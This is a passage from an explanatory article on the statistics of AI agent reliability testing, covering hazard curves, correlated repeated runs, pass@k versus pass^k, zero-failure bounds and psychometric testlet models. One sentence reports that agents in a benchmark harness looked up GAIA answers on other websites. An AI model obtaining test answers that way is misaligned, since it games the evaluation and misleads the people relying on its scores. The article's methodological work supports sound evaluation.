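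Better data on short tasks would help, but a lot is needed. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored. If 2% were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero. Hamilton calculates that studying failure rates of around one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

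The choice of curve also affects forecasts. If horizons double every seven months, as METR's original paper estimated, then under a constant hazard the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. With the Weibull curve in the table, the delay is about six years. Ord considers the Weibull curve slightly more plausible a priori, but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

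### Why a falling hazard need not mean safer runs

A hazard estimated from many tasks together can fall even if it stays constant within each task. Suppose half the tasks at every length are easy and half are hard. The agent gets through each hour of an easy task with probability 0.9 and each hour of a hard one with probability 0.3.

| Task length | Success, easy tasks | Success, hard tasks | Success, all tasks | Apparent pass rate for the last hour |
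|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 9% | 45% | 75% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 3% | 38% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 1% | 33% | 88% |

The second hour looks easier than the first because most runs on hard tasks have already failed by then. Of the runs that survive the first hour, 75% (45/60) also survive the second. Easy tasks make up half of all runs at the start, 75% of those still going after one hour, and 90% after two. A Weibull curve through the pooled success rates at one and two hours has k = 0.64, close to the value Ord gives for real agents, even though k is exactly 1 for every task in the example.

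Demographers have long known this effect. In any group of people, animals or machines, those at highest risk tend to die or fail first, so the pattern for the group can differ surprisingly from the pattern for its members (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985, *Heterogeneity's ruses*). Ord also described the effect before Hamilton's analysis, showing in *The Lindy Effect* (2023) that things with longer pasts can have longer expected futures even when their hazards are constant or rising, provided we are uncertain how high those hazards are. A footnote to the half-life essay applied the point to tasks of different difficulty, but the post accepting Hamilton's result does not discuss it.

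Pooling easy and hard tasks can hide a rising chance of failure. Suppose an agent attempts equal numbers of each, and passes the first hour of easy tasks 95% of the time and the second 90%, while the rates for hard tasks are 20% and 10%. The chance of failure rises for both kinds of task, but the pooled pass rate still increases from 57.5% in the first hour to 76% in the second.

Zhao proved that if all tasks have the same k but differ in difficulty, and the mix of difficulties is the same at every length, the k fitted to the pooled data can be lower than the k within tasks but never higher. A fitted k of 0.6 therefore shows only that k within tasks is at least 0.6, so the hazard within a task could be falling, constant or rising. In a simulation with a constant hazard within every task, the fitted k was 0.53.

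The reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) found that tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty, which fits this explanation. Mittal found that even on synthetic tasks with a controlled number of steps, how steeply success declined depended almost as much on the kind of task as on the model. The decline was steepest on a task in which one misapplied edit spoils every later step.

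Results from different tasks don't always form a valid survival curve. Such a curve can't rise, because a run that has failed can't succeed later. But in Khanal and colleagues' data, average success across the ten models was slightly higher on very long tasks than on long ones.

Errors in the estimated task lengths can also make the hazard appear to fall. In its note on modelling choices, METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. When some short tasks are recorded as long and some long tasks as short, success appears to decline more gradually with length than it really does, which lowers the fitted k. METR's rough correction for these errors makes the curves of the most capable models steeper, lowering their 50% horizons by about 30% and raising their 80% horizons by about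 20%, though both figures are very uncertain.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Repeated runs can help distinguish a mixture of easy and hard tasks from a hazard that falls during each task. Suppose the agent in the example attempts every one-hour task twice. It succeeds both times on 81% of the easy tasks and 9% of the hard ones, or 45% overall, which is also its success rate on two-hour tasks. The rates match because, with a constant hazard, two separate hours carry the same risk as two hours in a row. If all tasks were equally difficult and the hazard fell during each one, the agent would succeed both times on only 36% of one-hour tasks (0.6 × 0.6), but it could still succeed on 45% of two-hour tasks. A higher success rate on two-hour tasks than on pairs of one-hour runs therefore suggests a falling hazard, and a lower rate suggests a rising one.

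Zhao applied this idea to METR's records and found no evidence of a falling hazard in any of the main analyses. In the newer of two data releases, the main analysis indicated a rising hazard for nine of the ten most capable models, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. An anonymous paper that Zhao cites, using the same data and a similar approach, also concluded that the declining hazard comes from pooling.

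The comparison assumes that a two-hour task starts out no harder than a one-hour task. If longer tasks are harder from the start, fewer runs will succeed even when the hazard is constant, and the hazard will appear to rise within runs. Records of final outcomes usually can't distinguish these possibilities. In Zhao's own experiments, models did worse on the same first steps when the task was longer, so the assumption can fail.

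Testers can avoid the assumption by running the same task several times and recording which runs are still correct halfway through. If the hazard is constant, each task's chance of success at the end equals the square of its chance at the halfway point. Zhao checked this on chains of simple arithmetic. With Qwen3-8B and 48 steps, the share of runs that finished correctly was 50 to 63 percentage points lower than a constant hazard would give. With gpt-oss-20b and 96 steps, it was 13 points lower. So the hazard was higher in the second half for at least some of the chains.

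When Qwen3-8B did steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct value, its failure rate returned to about that of an ordinary 24-step task, so the later steps were not harder in themselves. The shorter lists in the prompt or the absence of the model's own earlier reasoning may explain the drop. These results come from two small models on synthetic arithmetic, and the hazard may follow a different pattern in office or software work. The same halfway check would work there if testers ran each task several times and recorded a suitable milestone.

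### Comparing agents with people

Hamilton takes the lower k for people, 0.37 compared with at least 0.6 for the best models, as a sign that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later. But the human curve combines many people, while each agent's curve describes a single model. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with an average of about five years' experience, and some of them will be much better at a given task than others.

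Differences between people lower k in the same way as differences between tasks. If a group of people attempts the easy and hard tasks from the example, and half of them have a third of the agent's hazard while half have three times as much, the group still succeeds on about 60% of one-hour tasks. But it succeeds on 48% of two-hour tasks, compared with the agent's 45%. The fitted k is 0.52 for the group and 0.64 for the agent, even though nobody in the group recovers from mistakes better than the agent does and nobody's hazard changes during a task.

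People also often failed METR's tasks for reasons that had little to do with the task. If such failures are as common on short tasks as on long ones, they lower the success rate on short tasks and flatten the human curve further. A better comparison would take people who had each attempted many tasks of different lengths and fit a separate curve for each person. Those curves would still combine tasks of different difficulty, so testing whether people become less likely to fail as they work would also require records of their progress within each attempt.

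## What repeated runs of the same task tell us

### Why ten runs are not ten tasks

If an agent completes one retailer's stock order in nine runs out of ten, testers learn a good deal about that job but much less about how the agent would do for another retailer, whose files may be messier. Running ten different jobs once each would give a better estimate of how often the agent succeeds in general.

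Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated a test of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, drawing each task's success rate at random between 0 and 100%. The average success rate was 48.25%. Treating the 400 results as independent gives this average a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure for tasks of this kind is 7.3 points. More runs per task would keep shrinking the first figure, even though the test would still contain only 20 tasks.

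A small standard error is correct if the question is only how well the agent does on those 20 tasks. The only uncertainty is then the noise between runs, which contributes about 2 points in the simulation and which testers can make as small as they like by adding runs. *BC-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents on business software, measures this kind of uncertainty. It computes its confidence interval by resampling five overall scores, one for each pass through the benchmark, so the interval covers run-to-run noise on a fixed set of tasks. But people deciding whether to rely on an agent usually care about tasks outside the test.

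### The correlation between runs

Suppose an agent's success rate on task i is p_i, and its average over all tasks is μ. The correlation between two runs of the same task is

ρ = Var(p_i) / (μ(1 − μ)).

The ratio ρ is the variance of success rates across tasks divided by the variance of a single pass-or-fail result on a task drawn at random. If the agent has the same success rate on every task, ρ is 0. If it always succeeds on some tasks and never on the others, ρ is 1.

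In the example of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on easy tasks and 10% of the time on hard ones, each rate is 0.4 away from the average of 0.5. The variance is therefore 0.16, and the correlation ρ is 0.16/0.25, or 0.64. After one success, the expected success rate on a second run of the same task rises from μ to μ + ρ(1 − μ), here from 50% to 82%.

The design effect is the factor by which dependence inflates the variance of an average, compared with the same number of independent observations. According to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), Kish introduced it in 1965 for surveys that sample people in groups. With m runs per task, it is

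1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Let σ² be the variance of a single result and ρ the correlation between the results of any two runs. The variance of the sum of m results is the sum of m terms of σ², one for each run, and m(m − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of different runs. This equals mσ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ), compared with mσ² if the results were uncorrelated.

With 10 runs on each of 50 tasks and ρ = 0.7, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3. The 500 runs therefore give about as much information on average success as 500/7.3, or 68, independent observations. One run per task would have given 50, and no number of runs on these 50 tasks could give more than 50/0.7, or about 71. The table shows other ways to divide 500 runs among tasks at the same correlation.

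| Tasks | Runs per task | Design effect | Equivalent independent observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1.0 | 500 |
| 250 | 2 | 1.7 | 294 |
| 100 | 5 | 3.8 | 132 |
| 50 | 10 | 7.3 | 68 |
| 10 | 50 | 35.3 | 14 |

A correlation of 0.7 between runs of the same task is realistic. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) reports about 0.70 on FRAMES, a set of retrieval and reasoning questions, but only 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The study ran each FRAMES question 64 times, which at a correlation of 0.70 is equivalent to about 1.4 independent observations. The correlation can be higher when a language model judges the same item repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found values between 0.50 and 0.93 on one set of items, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and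 1.81 independent ones.

The correlation depends on both the agent and the choice of tasks. Adding trivial and impossible tasks to a benchmark raises it, even if the agent is erratic on the remaining tasks. Agents also differ in how consistently they perform the same tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks and found that the share with varying results ranged from 18% to 46% across models.

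### Standard errors clustered by task

Testers can allow for the correlation without estimating it separately. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, for questions that come in related groups. With runs grouped by task, the formula is

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄),

where SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, n the total number of runs, s_i the result of run i and s̄ the overall average. The sum covers all ordered pairs of different runs of the same task. If runs of a task tend to be above or below the average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

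When every task has the same number of runs, averaging each task's runs and computing an ordinary standard error from those averages is simpler and gives almost the same answer. If the agent in the 50-task example succeeds in 60% of its 500 runs, the standard error is 2.2 points when the runs are treated as independent, giving a 95% interval of about 4 points either side. Accounting for clustering by task raises the standard error to 5.9 points and widens the interval to almost 12 points either side.

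We can often compare two agents much more precisely if both attempt the same tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared the model Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training, using the business tasks from *One Success Isn't Reliability*. On 104 banking tasks, the model's average success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, with standard errors of 3.0 and 3.4 points. If the two versions had attempted different sets of tasks, the standard error of the 14.5-point gain would have been about 4.5 points. It was only 1.2 points because a task that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other, and subtracting one score from the other removes most of the effect of that shared difficulty.

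### The beta-binomial model

The design effect describes the precision of an average, but pass^k and pass@k depend on how success rates vary from task to task. The beta-binomial model gives each task its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and treats runs of that task as independent. Beta distributions are a family of curves between 0 and 1 that can have one peak in the middle or pile up at the ends. Two numbers fix the shape:

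a = μ(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − μ)(1 − ρ)/ρ.

For a mean of 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, a is 0.8 and b is 0.2. Most tasks then have success rates near 100%, and a small group has rates near zero.

After s successes in s runs of a task, the chance that the next run also succeeds is (a + s)/(a + b + s). In this example, the chance starts at 80% and rises to 90%, 93%, 95% and 96%, because each success makes it more likely that the task is easy. The product of these five numbers, 61%, is the chance that all five runs succeed. If every task had a success rate of 80%, that chance would be 33%.

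Similarly, an agent that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again. The agent succeeds 80% of the time on average, but only 40% of the time on a second run if the first failed, and 16% of the time on a fifth run after four failures. The chance that all five runs fail is 5.9%, so at least one succeeds 94% of the time, compared with 99.97% if the runs were independent.

| k | pass^k, beta-binomial | pass^k, independent | pass@k, beta-binomial | pass@k, independent |
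|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 72% | 64% | 88% | 96% |
| 3 | 67% | 51% | 91% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 61% | 33% | 94% | 99.97% |
| 10 | 54% | 11% | 97% | over 99.99% |

Whenever success rates differ between tasks, whether or not they follow a beta distribution, putting the average rate into the formulas for independent runs understates how consistently the agent succeeds and overstates how much retries help. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, for example, tasks passed in 19.3% of single runs and passed all five runs in 13.8% of sequences of five, whereas the formula would give 0.03% for all five.

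GPT-5.2's results in *One Success Isn't Reliability* can be used to check the beta-binomial model. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46.3% of runs, with a 95% interval of 43.1% to 49.4% from resampling whole tasks. The width of this interval implies a correlation of about 0.5 between runs of the same task. With this mean and correlation, the beta-binomial predicts that GPT-5.2 would fail 78 of the 507 tasks in all 20 runs and complete 54 in all 20. The actual numbers were 77 and 44. The beta-binomial predicts somewhat too many perfect records, but a single success rate for all tasks would predict almost no tasks with the same result in every run. METR's records for GPT-5 also contain many such tasks.

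Estimates of pass^k can also be too high. *One Success Isn't Reliability* raises each task's observed success rate to the power k, so a task with 19 successes in 20 runs scores 36% on pass^20 even though one run failed. Milletarì and Kundu show that this method is biased upwards. It gives GPT-5.2 a pass^20 of 11.75%, while the standard estimate, the share of tasks that succeeded in all 20 runs, is 8.7% (44 of 507). The 46.89% figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from the same method and is probably also too high.

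pass@k and pass^k can rank agents in opposite orders. In *Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking work, two models attempted 25 tasks eight times each. In one setting, the Gemini model completed 19 tasks at least once but none all eight times, while the Opus model completed 17 at least once and six every time.

Comparing average success with pass@k also shows how an agent has improved. Further training raised Qwen3.8-27B's average success in all five business areas, but the difference in pass@5 was not statistically significant and pass@20 was almost unchanged. The training mainly made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

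*Bank-World* points out that these estimates predict future runs only if the runs are independent and equally likely to succeed, given the task and the setup. Updating the model halfway through a test breaks this condition, and so does retrying from files that the failed attempt damaged.

### Is reliability improving more slowly than accuracy?

The Princeton study *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, first released February 2026) examines whether agents are becoming more dependable as well as more capable. Its final version covers 15 models, each of which attempted every task five times. The tasks were 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The study left out the other 24 τ-bench airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them.

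The study uses twelve metrics in four groups:

- Consistency compares the results, actions and costs of repeated runs.
- Robustness measures how well success holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability compares the agent's stated confidence with its actual success.
- Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules, and how harmful the violations are.

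The overall reliability score averages the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide rare but severe failures.

Researchers found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed on some runs. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* describes the gap between pass@k and pass^k as "substantial" for all models.

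The team's current results, in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, show the same trend. Across the 15 agents tracked, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are among the newest models tracked, are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The tracker doesn't include the more capable models released later in 2026.

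Part of the slow gain comes from how the score works. Most agents already score close to 1 for coping with tool failures and changed formats, so these metrics leave little room for improvement. Outcome consistency, the metric for repeated results, has a different problem. For each task, it is

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly, so an agent that fails steadily gets a high score. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, an agent with 12.9% accuracy and another with 79.2% both score 0.84.

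Those figures let us estimate pass^2, which equals the average success rate minus the average of p(1 − p). It is about 8% for the first agent and 74% for the second, so dependable success can improve greatly while outcome consistency stays the same. This may also explain why smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, but a simpler explanation is that smaller models fail more consistently. They consider low accuracy a likely cause of the high consistency on the hardest GAIA questions.

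Outcome consistency is more useful for comparing agents of similar accuracy. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's results for GAIA, GPT-5.5 has an accuracy of 62.8% and an outcome consistency of 0.60, while another agent has 68.5% and 0.84. The estimated pass^2 is about 50% for GPT-5.5 and 64% for the other agent, a difference of about 14 percentage points, compared with 5.7 points in accuracy.

An error in the preprint made agents look less consistent than they were. Its formula gave a score of zero to every task without a unanimous result, so four successes in five runs counted the same as two or three. The final version corrects this. But with only five runs, a task on which the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding scores 0.2 on average instead of 0. Five runs can't split evenly. A three-to-two split scores 0.04, and more lopsided results score much higher.

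Faults in the test can also make an agent look consistent, because they can give every run of a task the same result whatever the agent's ability. When the Princeton team audited its harness, it found that agents could look up GAIA answers on other websites, and that they failed every spreadsheet task because software was missing. The team fixed both faults before publishing the final results.

An outside review of the preprint on PREreview argues that equal weights suit few real uses because in finance, for example, rule violations matter far more than varying costs. It also asks whether some of the twelve metrics measure the same property. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the weighting is subjective. They ran models at the least random setting where possible, which may make agents look more reliable than they would be at settings chosen for accuracy.

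Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent is guaranteed to be reliable only if its accuracy is perfect. Below that, one agent may fail on a fixed set of tasks that its users can learn to avoid, while another with the same accuracy fails unpredictably. This is their reply to a more basic objection, that separate reliability scores are unnecessary because capable agents will become reliable anyway.

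In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found some support for the objection. They ran five agents repeatedly on 39 tasks that involve reproducing published research, and the more accurate agents were also more consistent. But the agents succeeded in 93% of runs on average, and at that level outcome consistency can't fall below 0.74. The most accurate agents would therefore look consistent because of arithmetic alone, so the result provides little evidence about agents that still fail often.

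### What a record without failures shows

Suppose an agent completes n independent runs without failing. If its true failure rate were f, it would do this with probability (1 − f)^n. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible at 95% confidence. For large n, it is about

3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A record of 300 clean runs therefore supports a claim of 99% reliability, and a claim of 99.9% needs about 3,000. For work worth automating only at a 98% success rate, testers need about 150.

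A small number of runs gives only a rough estimate of how often an agent succeeds at a task. An agent that succeeds in 20 runs out of 20 could still have a true success rate of 86%. The usual formula for the standard error gives zero in this case, and Milletarì and Kundu warn against reading that zero as proof that the agent never fails.

Dependence between runs weakens the rule further. Suppose an agent completes all 10 runs on each of 50 tasks. If the 500 runs were independent, the upper limit on its failure rate for tasks of this kind would be 0.6%. If each task either always works or never works, repeating a task adds no information, and the limit for 50 observations is about 6%.

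With a correlation of 0.7, the 500 runs are equivalent to 68 independent ones, which gives a limit of 4.4%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes using an equivalent number of runs in this way as a rough approximation, because the design effect was developed for variances, and recommends the beta-binomial model instead. Under that model, an agent with a failure rate of 3.0% would have no failures in the 500 runs 5% of the time, so the limit is 3.0%. Both limits are far above the 0.6% that 500 independent runs would give.

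When an agent has passed every run, testers can't estimate the correlation, because that requires comparing tasks it often passes with tasks it often fails. They can use a value from an earlier test in which the agent sometimes failed, if they have reason to think it still applies. Otherwise, the cautious choice is to count tasks instead of runs. The same problem arises when every attempt at a dangerous task has failed.

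Repeated runs remain useful for finding intermittent failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. One of the four disrupted the model in about half of the sampled responses, so a single run would have missed the failure about half the time.

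Results on different tasks can also be correlated. Test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and an agent that handles one version of a template will probably handle the others. If the 50 tasks came from ten templates and all runs from the same template succeeded or failed together, the 500 clean runs would count as only ten independent observations. The agent's failure rate could then be as high as 26%.

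## Psychometric models for clusters of related test items

A typical reading test presents a passage followed by several questions. A student who keeps bees will probably do better on all the questions about a beekeeping passage than on those about other passages of the same difficulty. Psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities with tests, has models for such clusters of related questions. With some changes, these models can also describe the steps of an AI agent's chained task.

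### The basic item response model

A common item response model gives the chance that a test taker answers a question correctly as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

- θ is the test taker's ability, usually on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.
- b is the question's difficulty on the same scale. A test taker whose ability equals b has a 50% chance.
- a is the question's discrimination, or how steeply the chance of success rises with ability.

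The same formula is simpler in log-odds: log(P/(1 − P)) = a(θ − b). A student whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty answers correctly 73% of the time if a is 1, and 88% of the time if a is 2. For a student one unit below, the figures are 27% and 12%. In the simpler Rasch model, a is 1 for every question. Multiple-choice tests often need another parameter, c, for the chance that even a very weak student guesses the right option.

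Local independence lets us multiply these probabilities. Suppose an average student answers three questions with a = 1 and difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. The chances of a correct answer are 73%, 50% and 27%, so the student gets the first two right and the third wrong with probability 0.73 × 0.50 × 0.73, or 27%. Software can estimate a real student's ability by repeating this calculation for many values of θ and choosing the one that makes the student's answers most likely.

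The precision of the estimate also depends on local independence. Each question adds a²P(1 − P) to the test's information, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of that total. Thirty questions with a = 1 and a 50% chance of success contribute 30 × 0.25, or 7.5, which gives a standard error of 0.37. But if ten of those questions are about bees, the formula counts the student's knowledge of bees ten times as evidence of reading ability.

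### Where testlets came from

Wainer and Kiely introduced the word "testlet" in *CATs, Testlets, and Test Construction* (1986), a report that became a journal article the next year. They were concerned with computerized adaptive tests, which choose each question based on the test taker's earlier answers. An algorithm that picks questions one at a time may follow a question about which of several substances contains no "carbon dioxide (CO2)" with one about the chemical symbol for carbon dioxide. The first question would accidentally reveal the answer to the second, and only some test takers would get this hint. Wainer and Kiely proposed building tests from testlets, small bundles of questions that experts had checked as a unit.

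*What's a Testlet and Why Do We Need Them?* (Wainer, Bradlow and Wang, 2007) describes how the US military dealt with dependent questions when it computerized its entrance test. The paper version had passages of about 300 words with five questions each, but the scoring model assumed local independence, meaning that answers are independent of each other given the test-taker's ability. To satisfy this assumption, the developers cut the passages to about 120 words and asked one question about each. Scores on the new section correlated only 0.38 with scores on the old one, compared with a median of 0.72 for the other sections. The new section depended more on vocabulary and less on understanding a long text.

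Testers of agents face a similar choice. Splitting a long task into separate short ones removes much of the dependence between results, but the short tasks may no longer measure whether an agent can complete a long one.

### The testlet model

Bradlow, Wainer and Wang (1999), in *A Bayesian Random Effects Model for Testlets*, kept the passages and changed the model. The log-odds of a correct answer become

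a(θ − b − γ),

where γ is the test taker's own effect for that testlet. Every question on the passage shares the same γ, and each test taker has a different γ for each passage. A γ of 0.5 makes all the questions on the passage half a unit harder for this student, and a γ of −0.5 makes them half a unit easier. The minus sign is a convention, and some versions of the model add the effect instead.

The model assumes that γ averages zero across test takers and is unrelated to θ. If a passage is hard for everybody, its questions have higher values of b. Strong readers' better performance on the passage is already accounted for by θ. The γ term covers what remains, such as a test taker's interest in bees or misunderstanding of the first paragraph.

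The variance of γ measures how strongly the questions on a passage depend on one another. The model reduces to the standard one when the variance is 0, and when it is 1, students of equal ability differ as much on the passage as students in general differ in reading ability. The simulation studies reviewed in *Item Parameter Recovery for the Two-Parameter Testlet Model with Different Estimation Methods* (Luo, 2018) mostly use values between 0.25 and 2.

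Once we know both θ and γ, the answers are independent again, so we can multiply their probabilities. We do not observe γ, so we compute this product for each possible value of γ and average the results.

### A worked case

Suppose a group of students, all of average ability, answers five questions about a passage, and every question has a = 1 and b = 0. γ is −1 for half the students and 1 for the other half, so its variance is 1.

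| | Chance per question | Chance of all five right |
|---|---|---|
| Students with γ = −1 | 73% | 20.9% |
| Students with γ = 1 | 27% | 0.1% |
| Whole group | 50% | 10.5% |
| Standard model, no γ | 50% | 3.1% |

The standard model predicts the average score correctly, but it predicts perfect scores at less than a third of their true rate. It makes the same error for scores of zero. γ is usually assumed to follow a normal distribution rather than take two values. A normal distribution with the same variance gives a 9.6% chance of five correct answers.

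School tests are meant to estimate θ, so their results rarely include the chance of a perfect set of answers. For these tests, the main problem with ignoring γ is that the standard error comes out too small. The next table shows the correct standard error for a student of average ability on a 30-question test, again with a = 1 and b = 0 throughout. Someone who ignored γ would report 0.37 in every case.

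| Layout of the 30 questions | Variance of γ = 0.25 | Variance of γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 passages with 2 questions each | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 6 passages with 5 questions each | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 3 passages with 10 questions each | 0.47 | 0.71 |

With six passages and a variance of 1, the 30 questions give about as much information as 12 independent ones. More questions on the same passages would help only a little. With unlimited questions, we would learn θ − γ exactly for each passage, but we would still have only six such values, so the standard error could not fall below 1/√6, or 0.41. This minimum is higher than the 0.37 that the standard model gives for 30 questions.

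Frey, Seitz and Brandt (2016), in *Testlet-Based Multidimensional Adaptive Testing*, also found that precision fell as testlets grew longer and as the variance of γ rose, even though they used a testlet model in the analysis. Their simulations had three, six or nine questions per testlet. A testlet model estimates the loss of precision correctly, but only more passages can make up for it.

### The bifactor model

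In the testlet model, a question that discriminates well on general ability is also strongly affected by γ, because the discrimination parameter a multiplies both ability and γ. This is often unrealistic. One question on the beekeeping passage may ask what a common word means, and another may require the reader to picture the inside of a hive. Both may discriminate equally well between strong and weak readers, but knowing about bees helps only with the second.

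The bifactor model gives each question two separate discriminations. With the sign of the difficulty term as before, the log-odds are

a₁θ − a₂γ − b,

where a₁ applies to general ability and a₂ to the effect of the passage. The word question would have an a₂ near zero. Here b is no longer on the ability scale, because nothing multiplies it. The testlet model is the special case in which a₂ is proportional to a₁ for all questions on a passage, as Luo and Frey and colleagues both explain.

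Frey and colleagues cite comparisons in which the two models gave fairly similar results, but the more flexible bifactor model tended to find passage effects where there were none. In *An Information Correction Method for Testlet-Based Test Analysis*, Li (2009) notes that when the real effects are small, the data may not determine the bifactor model's parameters, and therefore recommends checking for dependence before using it.

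### Scoring a whole testlet as one item

An older remedy treats each passage as a single item. A passage with four questions becomes one item with five possible scores, from 0 to 4, and the model gives a probability for each score. Dependence between the four questions no longer matters, because the model uses only their total score. The model assumes only that the totals for different passages are independent given ability. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum proved in 1988 that this assumption can hold even when the answers within each passage depend on one another, and Wainer and colleagues use his result to justify the method.

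The total does not show which questions a student got right. Two students who each answer three of four questions correctly get the same score, even if one missed a question that separates strong readers sharply from weak ones and the other missed a question that barely separates them. The second student is probably the better reader. If all the questions have the same discrimination, the total contains all the information that the answers give about ability. Even then, the method no longer gives a difficulty for each question, so it can't show where students go wrong.

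### Detecting dependence with residuals

Before choosing a remedy, testers need to know whether the questions depend on one another beyond what ability explains. The most widely used check is Q3, which the psychometrician Wendy Yen introduced in 1984. It takes four steps:

1. Fit a standard item response model and estimate each test taker's ability.
2. Calculate each test taker's chance of answering each question correctly.
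3. Subtract this chance from the actual result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a predicted chance of 0.7, the residual is 0.3 for a right answer and −0.7 for a wrong one.
4. For each pair of questions, calculate the correlation between the two sets of residuals across all test takers.

If beekeepers do better than predicted on every question about the hive and other students do worse, the residuals for those questions are positively correlated, so Q3 is positive.

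Without any dependence, Q3 is slightly below zero on average because the ability estimate comes from the same answers. A student who does better than predicted on some questions must therefore do worse than predicted on others. Li gives the expected value as −1/(n − 1) for a test of n questions, which is −0.11 for ten questions and −0.03 for thirty. A Q3 of 0.1 is therefore further above the expected value on a short test than on a long one.

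Many researchers treat Q3 values above 0.2 as a sign of dependence, but Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017), in *Critical Values for Yen's Q3*, found published studies that used cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.7, often without giving a reason. They simulated tests without dependence, with 10 to 20 questions and 200 to 1,000 test takers, and recorded the largest Q3 in each. These chance values were larger with more questions and smaller with more test takers, so no single cut-off suits every test. They recommend simulating data without dependence for each test to see how large Q3 gets by chance. They also recommend subtracting the average Q3 of all pairs from the largest, which makes the result less sensitive to the number of questions.

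A high Q3 doesn't reveal its cause. A shared passage can produce it, and so can one answer that changes the next.

### What ignoring testlets cost in real tests

The clearest figures come from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. In *How Reliable is the TOEFL Test?*, Wainer and Lukhele (1997) estimated the reliability of four versions of the test with and without assuming local independence. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between test takers rather than measurement error. For the reading passages, assuming independence overstated reliability by as much as 40%. That would turn a true reliability of 0.5 into a reported 0.7. The longest testlets, in the newest version, showed the most dependence, and the listening testlets showed much less than the reading ones.

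For the whole test, however, the two methods gave almost the same reliability. This is probably because a full TOEFL covers many passages and other questions, so a student's lucky and unlucky topics largely cancel out.

Wainer and Wang (2001), in *Using a New Statistical Model for Testlets to Score TOEFL*, fitted the testlet model to 86 testlets, 50 for reading and 36 for listening. Assuming independence barely affected the estimated difficulties, but it biased the estimates of discrimination and guessing and substantially overstated the test's information. An analysis that assumes independence can therefore rank questions correctly by difficulty and still overstate how precisely the test measures people.

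These comparisons assume the testlet model is right. Lawrence (1995), in *Estimating Reliability for Tests Composed of Item Sets*, used a more direct check, based on the idea that people who take two versions of a reliable test should get similar scores. Lawrence estimated the reliability of the verbal part of the SAT, the American college entrance test, from two administrations. The result was lower than the usual estimate, which is based on how consistently students answer individual questions in a single administration. Estimates based on larger parts of the test came close to the two-administration result. Sireci, Thissen and Wainer (1991), in *On the Reliability of Testlet-Based Tests IRT*, likewise found that the usual method substantially overstated the reliability of two reading tests with four passages each.

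Understated standard errors also affect decisions. Bradlow and colleagues point out that an adaptive test often stops once the standard error is small enough, so it may stop too early. Frey and colleagues note that comparisons between groups, such as boys and girls or different countries, will produce too many statistically significant differences.

Li proposes correcting the standard error without fitting a testlet model. Some of the variation in answers that general ability and question difficulty don't explain comes from students doing better or worse on whole passages. If this share is ρ and each passage has k questions, the correction multiplies the squared standard error by the design effect, 1 + (k − 1)ρ, applied here to questions instead of runs. When ρ is 0.1, the standard error grows by 18% with five questions per passage and by 38% with ten.

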